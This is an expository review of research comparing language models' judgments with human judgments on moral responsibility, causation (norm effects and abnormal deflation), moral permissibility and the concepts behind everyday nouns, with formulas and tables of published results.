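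When Patient B stopped, the models' ratings shifted in the same pattern as the human ratings, and only slightly more. When he could not have known of the risk, the models' ratings of his responsibility dropped by two to three points, while the human ratings barely moved. This gap appeared in nearly every configuration, and it looks more like a real difference in what counts towards responsibility than an exaggeration of a human effect. The human figures come from a largely Western, educated sample, and another population might care more about what the patient knew.

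Hosseini and colleagues did not include the chairman case, so these results don't show how a 2026 model would answer it. The results do rule out the claim that models always magnify the patterns in human judgments.

### Asking for the spread directly

The correct-answer effect looks different when a model is asked to describe a crowd's answers rather than stand in for the crowd, as Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans and added 38 questions on family values from a survey of 32 countries. They compared several ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model. The usual way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The alternatives are to ask what share of people would choose each option, or to ask for the average and standard deviation of human answers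 and build a distribution from those.

To score the methods, they measured the distance between the predicted and the actual distributions. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the kidney case, a model that always decides at random is at a distance of about 0.71 from the people in the study by Hosseini and colleagues.

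Asking models directly recovered the range of human answers better than questioning them repeatedly. Models also predicted fairly well how much people would vary, but they were poor at predicting their own errors. The models tested on the family values had finished training before the survey data came out, so they could not have copied the answers from the published dataset.

If this holds up, a model that gives the same verdict on every run may still have information about human disagreement, and can estimate, when asked, that a third of people would say otherwise. But asking for a verdict and asking for an estimate test different things. A vegetarian may know quite accurately what share of her neighbours approve of eating beef, but her estimate doesn't show whether she approves. Similarly, a good estimate of human answers is evidence of what a model has learned about how people use a word.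 Repeated verdicts are more direct evidence of how the model itself sorts cases under that word, which is what matters when it follows an instruction.

### What agreement is supposed to justify

Much of the interest in these comparisons comes from a proposal to use models in place of human participants, on the grounds that models are fast, cheap and never tired. Dillion and colleagues (2023) are cautious about this. They suggest using models to try out ideas, pilot questionnaire items and check results after the human data have been collected, and they recommend that such evidence should change a researcher's opinion only a little. They also say that a model "can act as only a single participant", since training on many people's text tends to leave it with one typical opinion. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*,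 replied that human subjects are indispensable in various ways. Almeida and colleagues judge the more ambitious versions of the proposal "clearly off the mark, at least right now".

In their own results, GPT-4's judgments tracked people's closely on deception but poorly on consent, and nobody could have known this without the human data. This may be the hardest problem for using models in place of human participants. A researcher with a new question needs a reason to think that it resembles deception more than consent, and the most convincing reason would be a human study of that question. The objection is weaker against using models for pilot work, where a wrong answer wastes an afternoon.

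Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, traces the dispute to two questions in the philosophy of science: what makes one thing a scientific model of another, and whether we may trust a process whose workings are hidden. Those who trust the simulations tend to accept a record of correct predictions as enough, so they count better correlations and better-fitting distributions as progress. Those who distrust them want evidence that a model's internal processing corresponds to something in the human mind, which no number of matching verdicts could provide, because a faulty procedure can also produce correct results. Flórez Sánchez considers language models useful for exploration, provided that researchers supplement them with other methods.

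Model verdicts also have a use that does not depend on agreement with people, which *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* calls "non-predictive". It argues that misunderstanding and irrelevant influences distort people's reactions to thought experiments. A system free of both could give better verdicts, and its disagreement with people would not be a defect. Almeida and colleagues raise a similar possibility about hindsight. If the human pattern is a bias, reducing a model's excess bias should bring it closer to people only until both are equally biased. Reducing it further would lower the agreement.

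This use may help with questions about free will or probability, but it cannot answer a question about a folk concept. If the question is what ordinary speakers mean by "consent", their use of the word is the standard, and a model that departs from it is wrong about the folk concept even if it has a better one. For free will itself, popular opinion is not the standard, but the proposal still needs some independent evidence that the model's verdict is better. In the first test of the proposal, current models understood deterministic scenarios better than human participants did, but their answers still depended heavily on how the questions were framed and ordered.

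## Comparing what moves the verdict: causation and moral permissibility

Two judges can agree on nearly every case and still weigh the features differently. If the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues had included only cases in which the patient knew the risk, it would probably have shown agreement on responsibility, but not how much more a patient's ignorance affected the models' judgments than people's.

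This is why factor weights are better evidence about a concept than verdicts are. A weight measures part of what guides the sorting of cases, so it helps to predict verdicts on cases that nobody has tried yet. Weights also remove one common distortion. A judge who leans towards "yes" on every question will get many verdicts wrong, but the lean raises the answers with and without the factor alike, so it drops out when a researcher subtracts one from the other. (This works only while the answers have room to move. If 98% already say "yes", adding a factor can't raise the share much.)

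### One horse, two children

Much of the work on factor weights concerns the word "cause". Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, give the example of a merry-go-round horse that can support only one child. Suzy is sitting on it. Billy is not allowed on, but climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. People tend to name Billy, who broke the rule, as the cause, although the horse would have held if either child had stayed off.

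Billy's rule-breaking is a norm violation. Prescriptive norms concern what should happen, such as drivers keeping to a speed limit, and statistical norms concern what usually happens, such as a man coming home around six. People tend to call an event a cause more readily if it violates a norm. Likewise, more people call a machine a cause when it malfunctions than when it works properly.

The effect depends on the causal structure. The merry-go-round case is conjunctive, because it took both children to break the horse. In a disjunctive structure, either event alone is enough, as it would be if one child could break the horse and both jumped on at once.

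One explanation appeals to counterfactuals, or ways things could have gone differently. In *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, Icard and Knobe (2016) propose that people imagine these alternatives at random, but imagine normal ones more often. Someone thinking about the horse is therefore more likely to imagine Billy obeying the rule than Suzy getting off. The horse survives if Billy obeys the rule, so his climbing on seems to have made the difference.

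Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned this idea into a measure. Let $p$ be the probability that Billy climbs on in an imagined alternative. His causal strength is

$$\kappa = (1-p)N + pS$$

The first term covers the alternatives in which he stays off the horse. $N$ is 1 if the horse then survives, with everything else as it actually was, and 0 if it still breaks. The second term covers the alternatives in which he climbs on. $S$ is the probability that the horse then breaks when Suzy's behaviour may also vary.

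Suppose that a permitted act happens in half of the imagined alternatives and a forbidden act happens in a tenth. In the conjunctive case, $N$ is 1 and $S$ is the probability that Suzy is also on the horse, 0.5. Billy's causal strength is 0.75 if he may climb on and 0.95 if he may not. If he breaks the rule, Suzy's strength also falls, from 0.75 to 0.55. In the disjunctive case, $N$ is 0 and $S$ is 1, so $\kappa = p$. Breaking the rule then reduces Billy's strength from 0.5 to 0.1, because people readily imagine him staying off, and the horse would still have broken.

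This drop is called abnormal deflation, and the rise in the conjunctive case is called abnormal inflation. Icard and colleagues predicted the drop from their measure and then found it in two studies. Deflation is a useful test for language models because a system that merely associated rule-breakers with bad outcomes would get it wrong.

### Computing a weight

The usual measure of a factor's weight is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the average share of "yes" answers to the stories that contain the factor, minus the average share for those that don't:

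$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{k:\,T_{jk}=1} p_k \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{k:\,T_{jk}=0} p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of "yes" answers to story $k$, $T_{jk}$ is 1 if the story contains factor $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of stories with and without that factor. The table gives invented answers to the question of whether someone caused an accident.

| Story | People saying "yes" | Model runs saying "yes" |
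|---|---|---|
| She broke a rule by acting | 80% | 80% |
| She broke a rule by failing to act | 40% | 20% |
| She broke no rule and acted | 20% | 40% |
| She broke no rule and failed to act | 10% | 10% |

For people, the AMCE of rule-breaking is the average of 80 and 40 minus the average of 20 and 10, which is 45 points. The AMCE of acting is the average of 80 and 20 minus the average of 40 and 10, which is 25 points. The model's AMCEs are reversed, at 25 points for rule-breaking and 45 for acting, but its majority verdict matches people's on all four stories.

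The calculation is reliable here because the stories are fully crossed, with every combination of the two factors appearing equally often. Suppose instead that a researcher has ten stories. In four the agent breaks a rule by acting, in four she fails to act and breaks no rule, and the other two combinations appear once each. A judge who cares only about rules says "yes" 80% of the time when the agent breaks one and 10% of the time otherwise. The judge's average rate of "yes" answers is 66% for the five stories with an action and 24% for the five without one. The AMCE of acting is therefore 42 points, even though the judge ignores whether the agent acts.

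Even when the factors are crossed, the AMCE can miss opposing effects because it is an average. If breaking a rule raises the answers by 30 points in conjunctive stories and lowers them by 30 in disjunctive ones, its AMCE is zero. To detect abnormal deflation, a researcher has to calculate the weight of rule-breaking separately for each structure.

### The stories of 24 papers

Nie and colleagues transcribed 144 stories about causation from 20 cognitive science papers, and 62 moral dilemmas from four more. They collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from English speakers in the US and UK, or 5,150 in all. For the moral dilemmas, participants judged whether an act was permissible. The act often harmed a few people to save more.

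They first compared the models' verdicts with people's. A story counted as "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between, and they sorted the models' answers in the same way. GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the causation stories and 41.9% of the permissibility stories. A model that answered "ambiguous" to every permissibility story would have scored higher on those, at 47%.

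However, the comparison penalizes models that give the same answer every time. In trials, the chat models gave the same response to a story all ten times, so the researchers asked them only once per story and treated the answer as certain unless it was "not sure". A model that never answered "not sure" could not match people on any ambiguous story, which limits its score to 68% on causation and 53% on permissibility. The human labels are also imprecise because they rely on only 25 answers per story. A story that evenly divides the public has about a 23% chance of falling outside the ambiguous range.

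Another of their measures, which uses only the stories with a clear majority, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen "yes" story above a randomly chosen "no" story, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 reached 61% on causation and 74% on permissibility, so some of the disagreement is about clear cases.

#### Which factors mattered

For causation, annotators marked six factors: the causal structure, the kind of norm, whether the event was normal, whether the agent knew the act broke a norm, whether she acted or failed to act, and when the event happened. People were about 25 points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave abnormality more weight than people or any other model did, while the smaller models were no more likely to call abnormal events causes.

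Text-davinci-003 also shows that a model can agree with people relatively often while weighing the factors differently. It had the second-highest agreement on causation, 41.3%, and sorted the clear stories better than GPT-4. But when judging causes, people favour events that violate prescriptive norms, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT strongly favoured events that violate statistical norms. The older text-davinci-002 agreed with people on fewer stories, 37.8%, but its preference between the two kinds of norm was similar to people's.

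The moral stories varied five factors.

| Factor | What people tend to find more permissible | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Harm through a device rather than by hand | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared the tendency |
| Causal role | Harm as a side effect rather than as a means | No model showed a clear preference |
| Evitability | Harm to people who would have suffered it anyway | ChatGPT, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 gave this much more weight than other models |
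| Beneficiary | Acts that save the agent as well as others | Claude-v1 leaned the same way; text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way |
| Target | Acting on the threat, such as a runaway train, rather than on the victims | GPT-4 seemed to lean this way, but the margin of error includes zero |

Larger models were not consistently closer to people on these factors, and similar training did not produce similar weights.

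Nie and colleagues also searched automatically for instructions that would bring the models' verdicts closer to people's. The best one for text-davinci-002 on the moral stories described the respondent as a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results. It raised agreement from 32.3% to 40.4%, but it did so by imposing a principle that people don't apply consistently. In one story, killing five children in a wartime orphanage would save hundreds of others, and participants overwhelmingly refused.

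The weights need some caution because the stories do not include every combination of factors. Nie and colleagues argue that drawing the stories from many papers with different purposes should make the combinations random, but they concede that their selection may have biased the estimates.

People and models judged the same stories, so a gap between their AMCEs reflects a real difference in how they answered. But they may differ in how they respond to something that tends to accompany the named factor, rather than to the factor itself.

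### A rule-breaker who makes no difference

Almeida and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the crossed experiment in which Icard and colleagues found abnormal deflation. In one of its stories, a boss tells Suzy to arrive at exactly nine and tells Billy to stay away all morning. Both arrive at nine, and a motion detector goes off. In the conjunctive version, the detector responds only to more than one person, and in the disjunctive version one person is enough. In the control versions, Billy has permission to be there. The experiment had four stories with four versions each, 16 in total.

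Like people, all four models rated the agent in conjunctive stories as more of a cause when he broke a rule, although the effect in Claude 2.1 was small enough to be due to chance. The models differed on the disjunctive stories, where rule-breaking has a negative effect on people's ratings. The table gives this effect for each model as Cohen's d, and the correlation between each model's average ratings and the human averages across all 16 versions.

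| Model | Correlation with people | Effect of rule-breaking in disjunctive stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Llama 2 | 0.40 | -0.33 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Claude 2.1 | -0.01 | -0.48 |

GPT-4's judgments had by far the strongest correlation with people's, and the only statistically significant one, but its effect ran in the opposite direction from theirs. Claude 2.1's effect ran in the same direction as people's, even though its judgments did not correlate with theirs. A researcher who compared only averages would have concluded that GPT-4 had the more human concept of cause.

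The result for GPT-4 is more certain than the one for Claude. Each model gave only 100 responses, about six per version, and the margins of error for Claude and Llama 2 in the disjunctive stories include zero. However, both models' overall patterns differed significantly between the two structures, as the human pattern does. GPT-4 rated every case without a rule violation at exactly 4. Such uniformity can inflate Cohen's d but cannot reverse its sign.

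### Weights in newer models

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much particular features of a dilemma affect the moral judgments of 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages, and changed one feature at a time. One change spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family. Comparing each dilemma with its altered version kept the rest of the story fixed, which was not possible with the stories in MoCa. They also averaged over several question wordings and both orders of the answers.

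Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefit had the largest effect on most of them. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, it had the smallest effect, 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 12.2 for closeness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that responded more to suffering and closeness, but its answers did not reliably shift most on the same dilemmas as people's answers. For closeness, the correlation between its shifts and the human shifts was only 0.09.

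Agreement with people on the original dilemmas again did not reliably predict whether a model's judgments shifted as people's did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the dilemmas and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 35%, yet OpenHermes's shifts were closer to the human ones for two of the three changes. With 20 dilemmas, these correlations are imprecise (a value of 0.4 has a margin of error from roughly -0.05 to 0.7), so the ranking of individual models is unreliable. The difference between models and people in which change matters most is better supported, because it appears in most of the models. As with the choice of who gets the kidney, though, the question was what to do, not whether a word applies.

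Generated stories allow much larger crossed designs. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 driverless-car dilemmas, varying nine factors such as the age and species of the potential victims.

 The study collected the nine AMCEs of each model into a list and measured its distance from the human list:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{9}\left(\Delta_j^{model} - \Delta_j^{human}\right)^2}$$

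A distance of zero means the weights are identical, but any other value doesn't show which factors differ. Reporting only the distance therefore omits much of what the AMCEs were meant to show.

### Missed details and other senses of "cause"

A factor can have a different weight in a model's answers than in people's even if their concepts are the same. If a model fails to register that Billy was not allowed on the horse, rule-breaking will have no weight in its answer, whatever its concept of cause.

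Nie and colleagues checked for misreadings by asking four models to explain 80 answers that differed from people's, then counting the explanations that got the facts of the story wrong. The small model text-curie-001 got facts wrong in 8 of 10 causal stories, while GPT-4 made no such errors in 10 causal and 10 moral stories. This suggests that GPT-4's differences from people were not mainly misreadings, but zero errors in ten stories is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. A model can also state a fact correctly in its explanation even if that fact did not affect its answer.

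In another test, text-davinci-002 read the relevant passage of a story and was asked which version of a factor it contained. It distinguished prescriptive from statistical norms 97% of the time. But it distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect only 58% of the time, which is worse than always giving the more common answer (62.5%). This model, at least, may lack the preference for side effects because it fails to recognise them.

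*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that separates noticing the features of a case from weighing them. A language model lists the events in a story, then infers whether each possible cause was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it violated a norm, and whether somebody intended it. Fixed rules based on theories of causal judgment then turn these features into a "yes" or "no". For example, when an outcome needed several events together, the rules count an event as a cause if it violated a norm or somebody intended it.

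They tested the procedure on 1,093 questions, most of them about stories that GPT-4o had rewritten from older experiments. The table gives the share of answers that matched the accepted ones.

| Model | Unaided | After inferring the features | With fixed rules for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
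| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Inferring the features first hardly helped GPT-4o, but replacing its final judgment with the rules added almost ten points. Much of its disagreement with people therefore seems to come from how it combines features. For Qwen2.5-72B, however, the rules added nothing once it had inferred the features. Misidentified features also cause errors. With the correct features, the rules give the accepted answer for every rewritten story, so most of the remaining errors must come from the first two steps.

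The benchmark favours the rules, because Zhang and colleagues used them to check its answers. It also isn't a demanding standard, since four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged only 65.75%. The rules also don't fully reproduce the weights people give to different factors. When two events happen at the same time and each is sufficient for the outcome, the procedure picks the one with more responsibility, judged from norms and intentions. If it picks the rule-breaker's event, breaking a rule makes him more of a cause, which is the opposite of abnormal deflation.

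#### Causing and being to blame

"Billy caused it" can also be a way of blaming Billy. Some psychologists explain the human norm effect this way, but abnormal deflation is hard to reconcile with that account. When one person is enough to set off the detector, Billy disobeys his boss just as much, yet people call him less of a cause than if he had permission to be there. Malfunctions also affect people's causal judgments about machines, which counts against the account unless people blame machines.

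GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, however, rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in both structures, as a blame reading predicts. Almeida and colleagues mention two possible explanations, a stronger tendency to moralise causation and lower sensitivity to causal structure. Asking the models whether the detector would have gone off if only Suzy had come in could help to separate the two. A model that answers correctly and still rates Billy, who was forbidden to come in, as more of a cause has not overlooked the structure.

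Insensitivity to structure seems less likely to be a general explanation for newer models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested models and people on situations in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. Once the effect has occurred, learning that one cause is present makes the other less likely, because the first already explains the effect. Most models made this inference strongly, while people made it only weakly. People also tended to treat the two causes as related when they were not, which most models didn't do. But these tasks test judgments about how probable a cause is, and a model could judge probabilities well and still use "caused" to assign blame.

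People may also consider their listener when choosing what to call a cause. *Learning from explanations* reports that people who know the causal structure can infer from an explanation how normal the cited cause was. Saying that Billy caused the break therefore conveys that he did something unusual. A model might give such information more or less weight than people do.

Whether a blame reading counts as a difference in concepts depends on how widely the model applies it. If a model uses "caused" to mean "is to blame for" in every story, blame guides how it sorts cases, and its concept of cause differs from the folk concept. If it does so only when a person breaks a rule, and otherwise uses the word as people do, it may have both senses but apply them in different cases than people do. Stories about faulty machines, or about people who could not have known the rule, would help distinguish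 these possibilities, because they keep the norm violation and remove most of the blame.

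## Concepts of everyday objects and categories

A judgment that someone caused something, or harmed someone intentionally, may partly be a judgment of the person, so it is hard to say what a model has got wrong when it differs from people. Ordinary nouns raise this problem much less, because calling a rag on a stick a mop doesn't usually express blame. Psychologists have also studied such nouns for half a century and developed several tests besides the vignette, so researchers can check whether different tests of the same model agree.

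The tests draw on three views of what a concept of an everyday object or category is. On the definition view, a concept is a list of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, as "unmarried" and "man" are for "bachelor". If this is right, people should sort cases cleanly and consider every bird an equally good example of a bird. On the prototype view, which Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, a concept centres on typical members. People should rate a robin as a better example of a bird than an ostrich, recognise the robin as a bird faster, and hesitate over borderline cases. On the theory view, a concept is part of a set of beliefs about causes, and those beliefs can override appearances. When Frank Keil described a raccoon that surgeons had altered to look and act like a skunk, people still judged it to be a raccoon.

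### What makes a mop a mop

HIPE theory, which Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman published in 2004, applies the theory view to artifacts, the objects people make for a purpose. The letters stand for history, intentions, physical structure and events. The theory connects these four factors in a causal graph with two chains. In one, the reason somebody made an object determines its structure. In the other, the user's goal determines what she does with the object. Both the structure and the user's action affect whether the job gets done.

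History and goal are therefore distal causes, which work through the proximal ones, structure and action. Once a person knows the proximal causes, the distal ones should tell her little more. In its pure form this is

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{structure, action, history, goal}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{structure, action})$$

and statisticians call it screening off. If the thing in the kitchen is a bundle of thick cloth on a stick and somebody presses the cloth into a puddle, it hardly matters to the puddle why anyone made it.

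To test the theory, Chaigneau and his colleagues wrote vignettes about a mop, a pencil and a whistle. In the standard mop story, Jane wants to wipe up some water and has nothing to use, so she attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick and leaves it in the kitchen. Later John wants to wipe up a spill, finds the object and presses the cloth against the water. Each other version spoils one of the four factors. In the version that spoils the structure, Jane still makes the object for mopping, but the bundle is made of plastic bags and won't soak up water. Participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7: whether it is appropriate to call the object a mop, whether the story illustrates the function of a mop, and whether John is likely to have wiped up the spill.

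In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) gave the same stories to GPT-4, to an older GPT-3 model (text-davinci-002) and to Falcon-40B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute. Like the human participants, the models first received instructions and practice questions. They then saw the standard story, followed by the others in random order, and their earlier answers stayed in the prompt. The table shows each factor's weight, which is the number of points the average rating fell when the story spoiled that factor.

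| Question and respondent | History | Goal | Action | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did John wipe up the spill? People | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Did John wipe up the spill? GPT-4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Is it a mop? People | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Is it a mop? GPT-4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Is it a mop? Falcon-40B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Is it a mop? GPT-3 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

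(The rows about the spill and the mop average over all three objects, so they also cover the matching questions about pencils and whistles.)

People's expectations about the spill follow the graph closely, since action and structure matter far more than history and goal. Their judgments about the name follow it less closely, because structure matters more than anything else. Musker and Pavlick find this reasonable because flattening a bowl does more to stop it being a bowl than using it as a spoon does.

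GPT-4's weights are very close to the human ones and depart from the theory in the same way. Across all the comparisons, its rank correlation with people was 0.92. When GPT-4 had to answer "yes" or "no", the correlation was 0.88, and only a spoiled structure changed its answers about the name. When it answered on a scale, the other factors lowered its ratings too. A concept can therefore appear all-or-nothing because of the answer format, and this may also be the case when a model shows the correct-answer effect on a yes-or-no question.

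GPT-3 reversed the human pattern. A spoiled history lowered its ratings of how well the object's name fit more than a spoiled structure did, so it rated a bundle of cloth with the wrong origins as less of a mop than a bundle of plastic bags. Musker and Pavlick suspect that GPT-3 could not use a seven-point scale. When it answered "yes" or "no" instead, its correlation with people rose from 0.67 to 0.81, and it ranked the proximal factor above the distal one in five of six comparisons, where guessing would give three. They still don't count this as a success. When they used the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers, the score was four out of six, and five other ways of presenting the stories gave correlations of only 0.28 to 0.5. GPT-3 also apparently did not separate being a mop from having worked as one, since its answers to the three questions correlated at 0.85 or higher,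 whereas people's answers about the name correlated at only about 0.6 with their answers to the other two.

Falcon-40B got all twelve such comparisons right across both answer formats. But a follow-up experiment considerably weakened the case for Falcon. It kept structure and action intact and spoiled the history, the goal or both. People lower their ratings a little when either is spoiled and more when both are. GPT-4 and GPT-3 did the same, while Falcon showed no reliable effect. GPT-3's success here is less impressive than it looks, because a model that gives history and goal too much weight will easily pass a test of whether they matter at all.

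The close match for GPT-4 comes from a test that used three household objects and stories that had been in print since 2004, whereas the best evidence of a shared concept would be agreement on new cases. Musker and Pavlick are reluctant to call the model's processing human-like. They point out that psychologists usually take success on such tests to show that a person's concepts are grounded in handling things and pursuing goals. If a model trained only on text, or on text and images, passes without that grounding, the test may not detect grounding in people either.

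### Ratings, odd ones out and bears with hormones

Psychologists have three other common ways to probe the concept behind a noun, and none of them needs a story.

Typicality ratings come directly from the prototype view. Participants rate how good an example of a category each item is, and they rate a dress as a better example of clothing than a bandaid. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) digitised the classic ratings by Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 models. It used each word's embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents the word, to calculate which words lie close together, and did not ask the models for ratings. Grouping the items by closeness recovered the human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 at each model's best layer on a scale where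 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for most models, the embeddings matched typicality within a category only weakly, with correlations below 0.2.

The weak correlations come from the embeddings of single words, before the model has processed any context. A model's answer to "How good an example of clothing is a bandaid?" draws on much more than one word's embedding, so the correlations don't show that a chatbot can't tell a typical garment from an odd one. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so Shani and colleagues could not apply it to GPT-5 or Claude.

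In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (*VICE*, 2022), and picks the one least like the other two. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two. For example, a tomato may go with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but not if the third object is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks (*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, 2019). Researchers have collected 4.7 million of these choices from 12,340 people for a set of 1,854 objects (*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, 2025).

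People often disagree on these choices, so no model can match everyone's. Based on how often participants agreed, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that no system could predict more than about 68% of the choices, compared with a third by guessing. The internal representations of Meta's LLaMA3-70B scored below that limit. Because the limit is about 68% rather than 100%, even a score of 60% would be quite good.

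The third probe is property induction, in which a participant is told that robins have a certain hormone and judges whether ostriches have it too. Most people extend the property more readily from robins to sparrows than to ostriches, which makes sense if the concept of a bird is organised around typical examples, but not if it is only a definition. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found that typicality moderately influenced the models of that time, both in such inferences and in their assessment of sentences like "a robin is a bird".

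#### All bears, bears and some bears

The wording of a fact also affects how readily people generalize it. In 2002, Susan Gelman, Jon Star and Jonathan Flukes told children and adults that "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears" had an unfamiliar property, then asked about a particular bear. People extended the property most readily after "all bears", less after "bears", and least after "some bears". The bare form, "bears", is a generic, a statement about a kind that allows exceptions, just as "dogs are friendly" can be true even if one dog is unfriendly.

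Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment on models that process both images and text, because the original had used pictures. They first checked that the models had the abilities the task requires. Ten models answered twenty questions about five photographs of each category, such as whether there was an aardvark in the picture. They also answered questions about "all" and "some", such as whether all the blocks on a table are red when 20 of the 20 blocks are red. Many of the models did no better than chance on this second test, apparently because they tend to answer "no". Without the check, that tendency could have been mistaken for a strange concept of "all". Only two models, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, were nearly perfect on every kind of "all" and "some" question.

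For the main experiment, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose 100 categories that both models had identified without error, and invented properties such as being "daxable" or having "the T9 hormone" so that the models could not answer from memory. They phrased the statements in 40 ways and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In both models, this share was highest for statements with "all", lower for generics and lowest for statements with "some", the same order as in humans. The order held whether the question came with a photograph or only mentioned "my bear".

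Averaging over 40 phrasings makes it unlikely that the order depends on one particular prompt, and the invented properties make it unlikely that the models recalled their answers. But matching the human order is a weak test, because a model could do so while extending generics far more or far less readily than people do. Padmanabhan and colleagues do not claim a closer match. Both models also belong to the same family, and both were less likely to extend generics for inanimate categories than for animals. Nobody seems to have tested people on inanimate categories in this way, so it is unknown whether people show the same difference.

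### Judging a case and associating two words

"Mop" and "bucket" go together in most people's minds and in most texts, but nobody who has the concept of a mop would classify a bucket as one. A test that measures how strongly two words are associated may therefore reveal little about which things either word applies to. The probes differ a good deal in how much they measure association rather than application.

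| Probe | Example | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Naming in a vignette | Is it appropriate to call this object a mop? | Whether a word applies to a described case |
| Category membership | Is a bandaid clothing? | Whether a word applies, with no story |
| Typicality rating | How good an example of clothing is a dress? | How well a word fits |
| Property induction | Bears have the T9 hormone. Does this bear? | How far new information spreads within a category |
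| Odd one out | Suit, flamingo, car | Which things seem alike |
| Free association | What comes to mind at "mop"? | Which words go together |
| Embedding distance | None; a calculation on the model | Which words the model represents alike |

Only answers to naming and membership questions are case judgments in the full sense. Typicality ratings come close, but people can rate an ostrich as a poor example of a bird without doubting that it is one. In induction tasks, people are told that an animal is a bear, for example, and infer what follows, so they don't judge membership. Odd-one-out tasks involve no words except the names of the objects. People's choices may depend on the objects' colour, use or usual location, and a person could change which of these she attends to without changing how she uses any noun.

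The difference between association and similarity also appears in models' internal representations. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight fine-tuned models a similarity-choice task and a free-association task, using 5,000 words and more than 17.5 million trials. The similarity choices matched the models' internal representations substantially better than the free associations did. A map of a model's vocabulary based on free associations will therefore differ from one based on similarity choices, though this does not make similarity choices a measure of concepts.

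#### Does one model give one answer?

If a single concept underlies a person's answers to all these tasks, the answers should be consistent with each other. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared three ways of measuring the distance, or dissimilarity, between any two of the 30 things. In the first, people list the features of each thing, and the researcher counts how many features the two share. In the second, people choose which of two things is more similar to a third. In the last, people rate how similar two things are on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much of the variation in one task's distances is shared with another's.

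| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triplet choices | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and direct ratings | 84% | less than half |
| Triplet choices and direct ratings | 72% | less than half |

The human figures are high even though the feature lists came from Belgian students working in Dutch and the other two sets of data came from Americans. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a common core underlies people's behaviour across tasks. They also conclude that GPT-3 may lack one, because a language model computes the meaning of each word afresh from the surrounding text.

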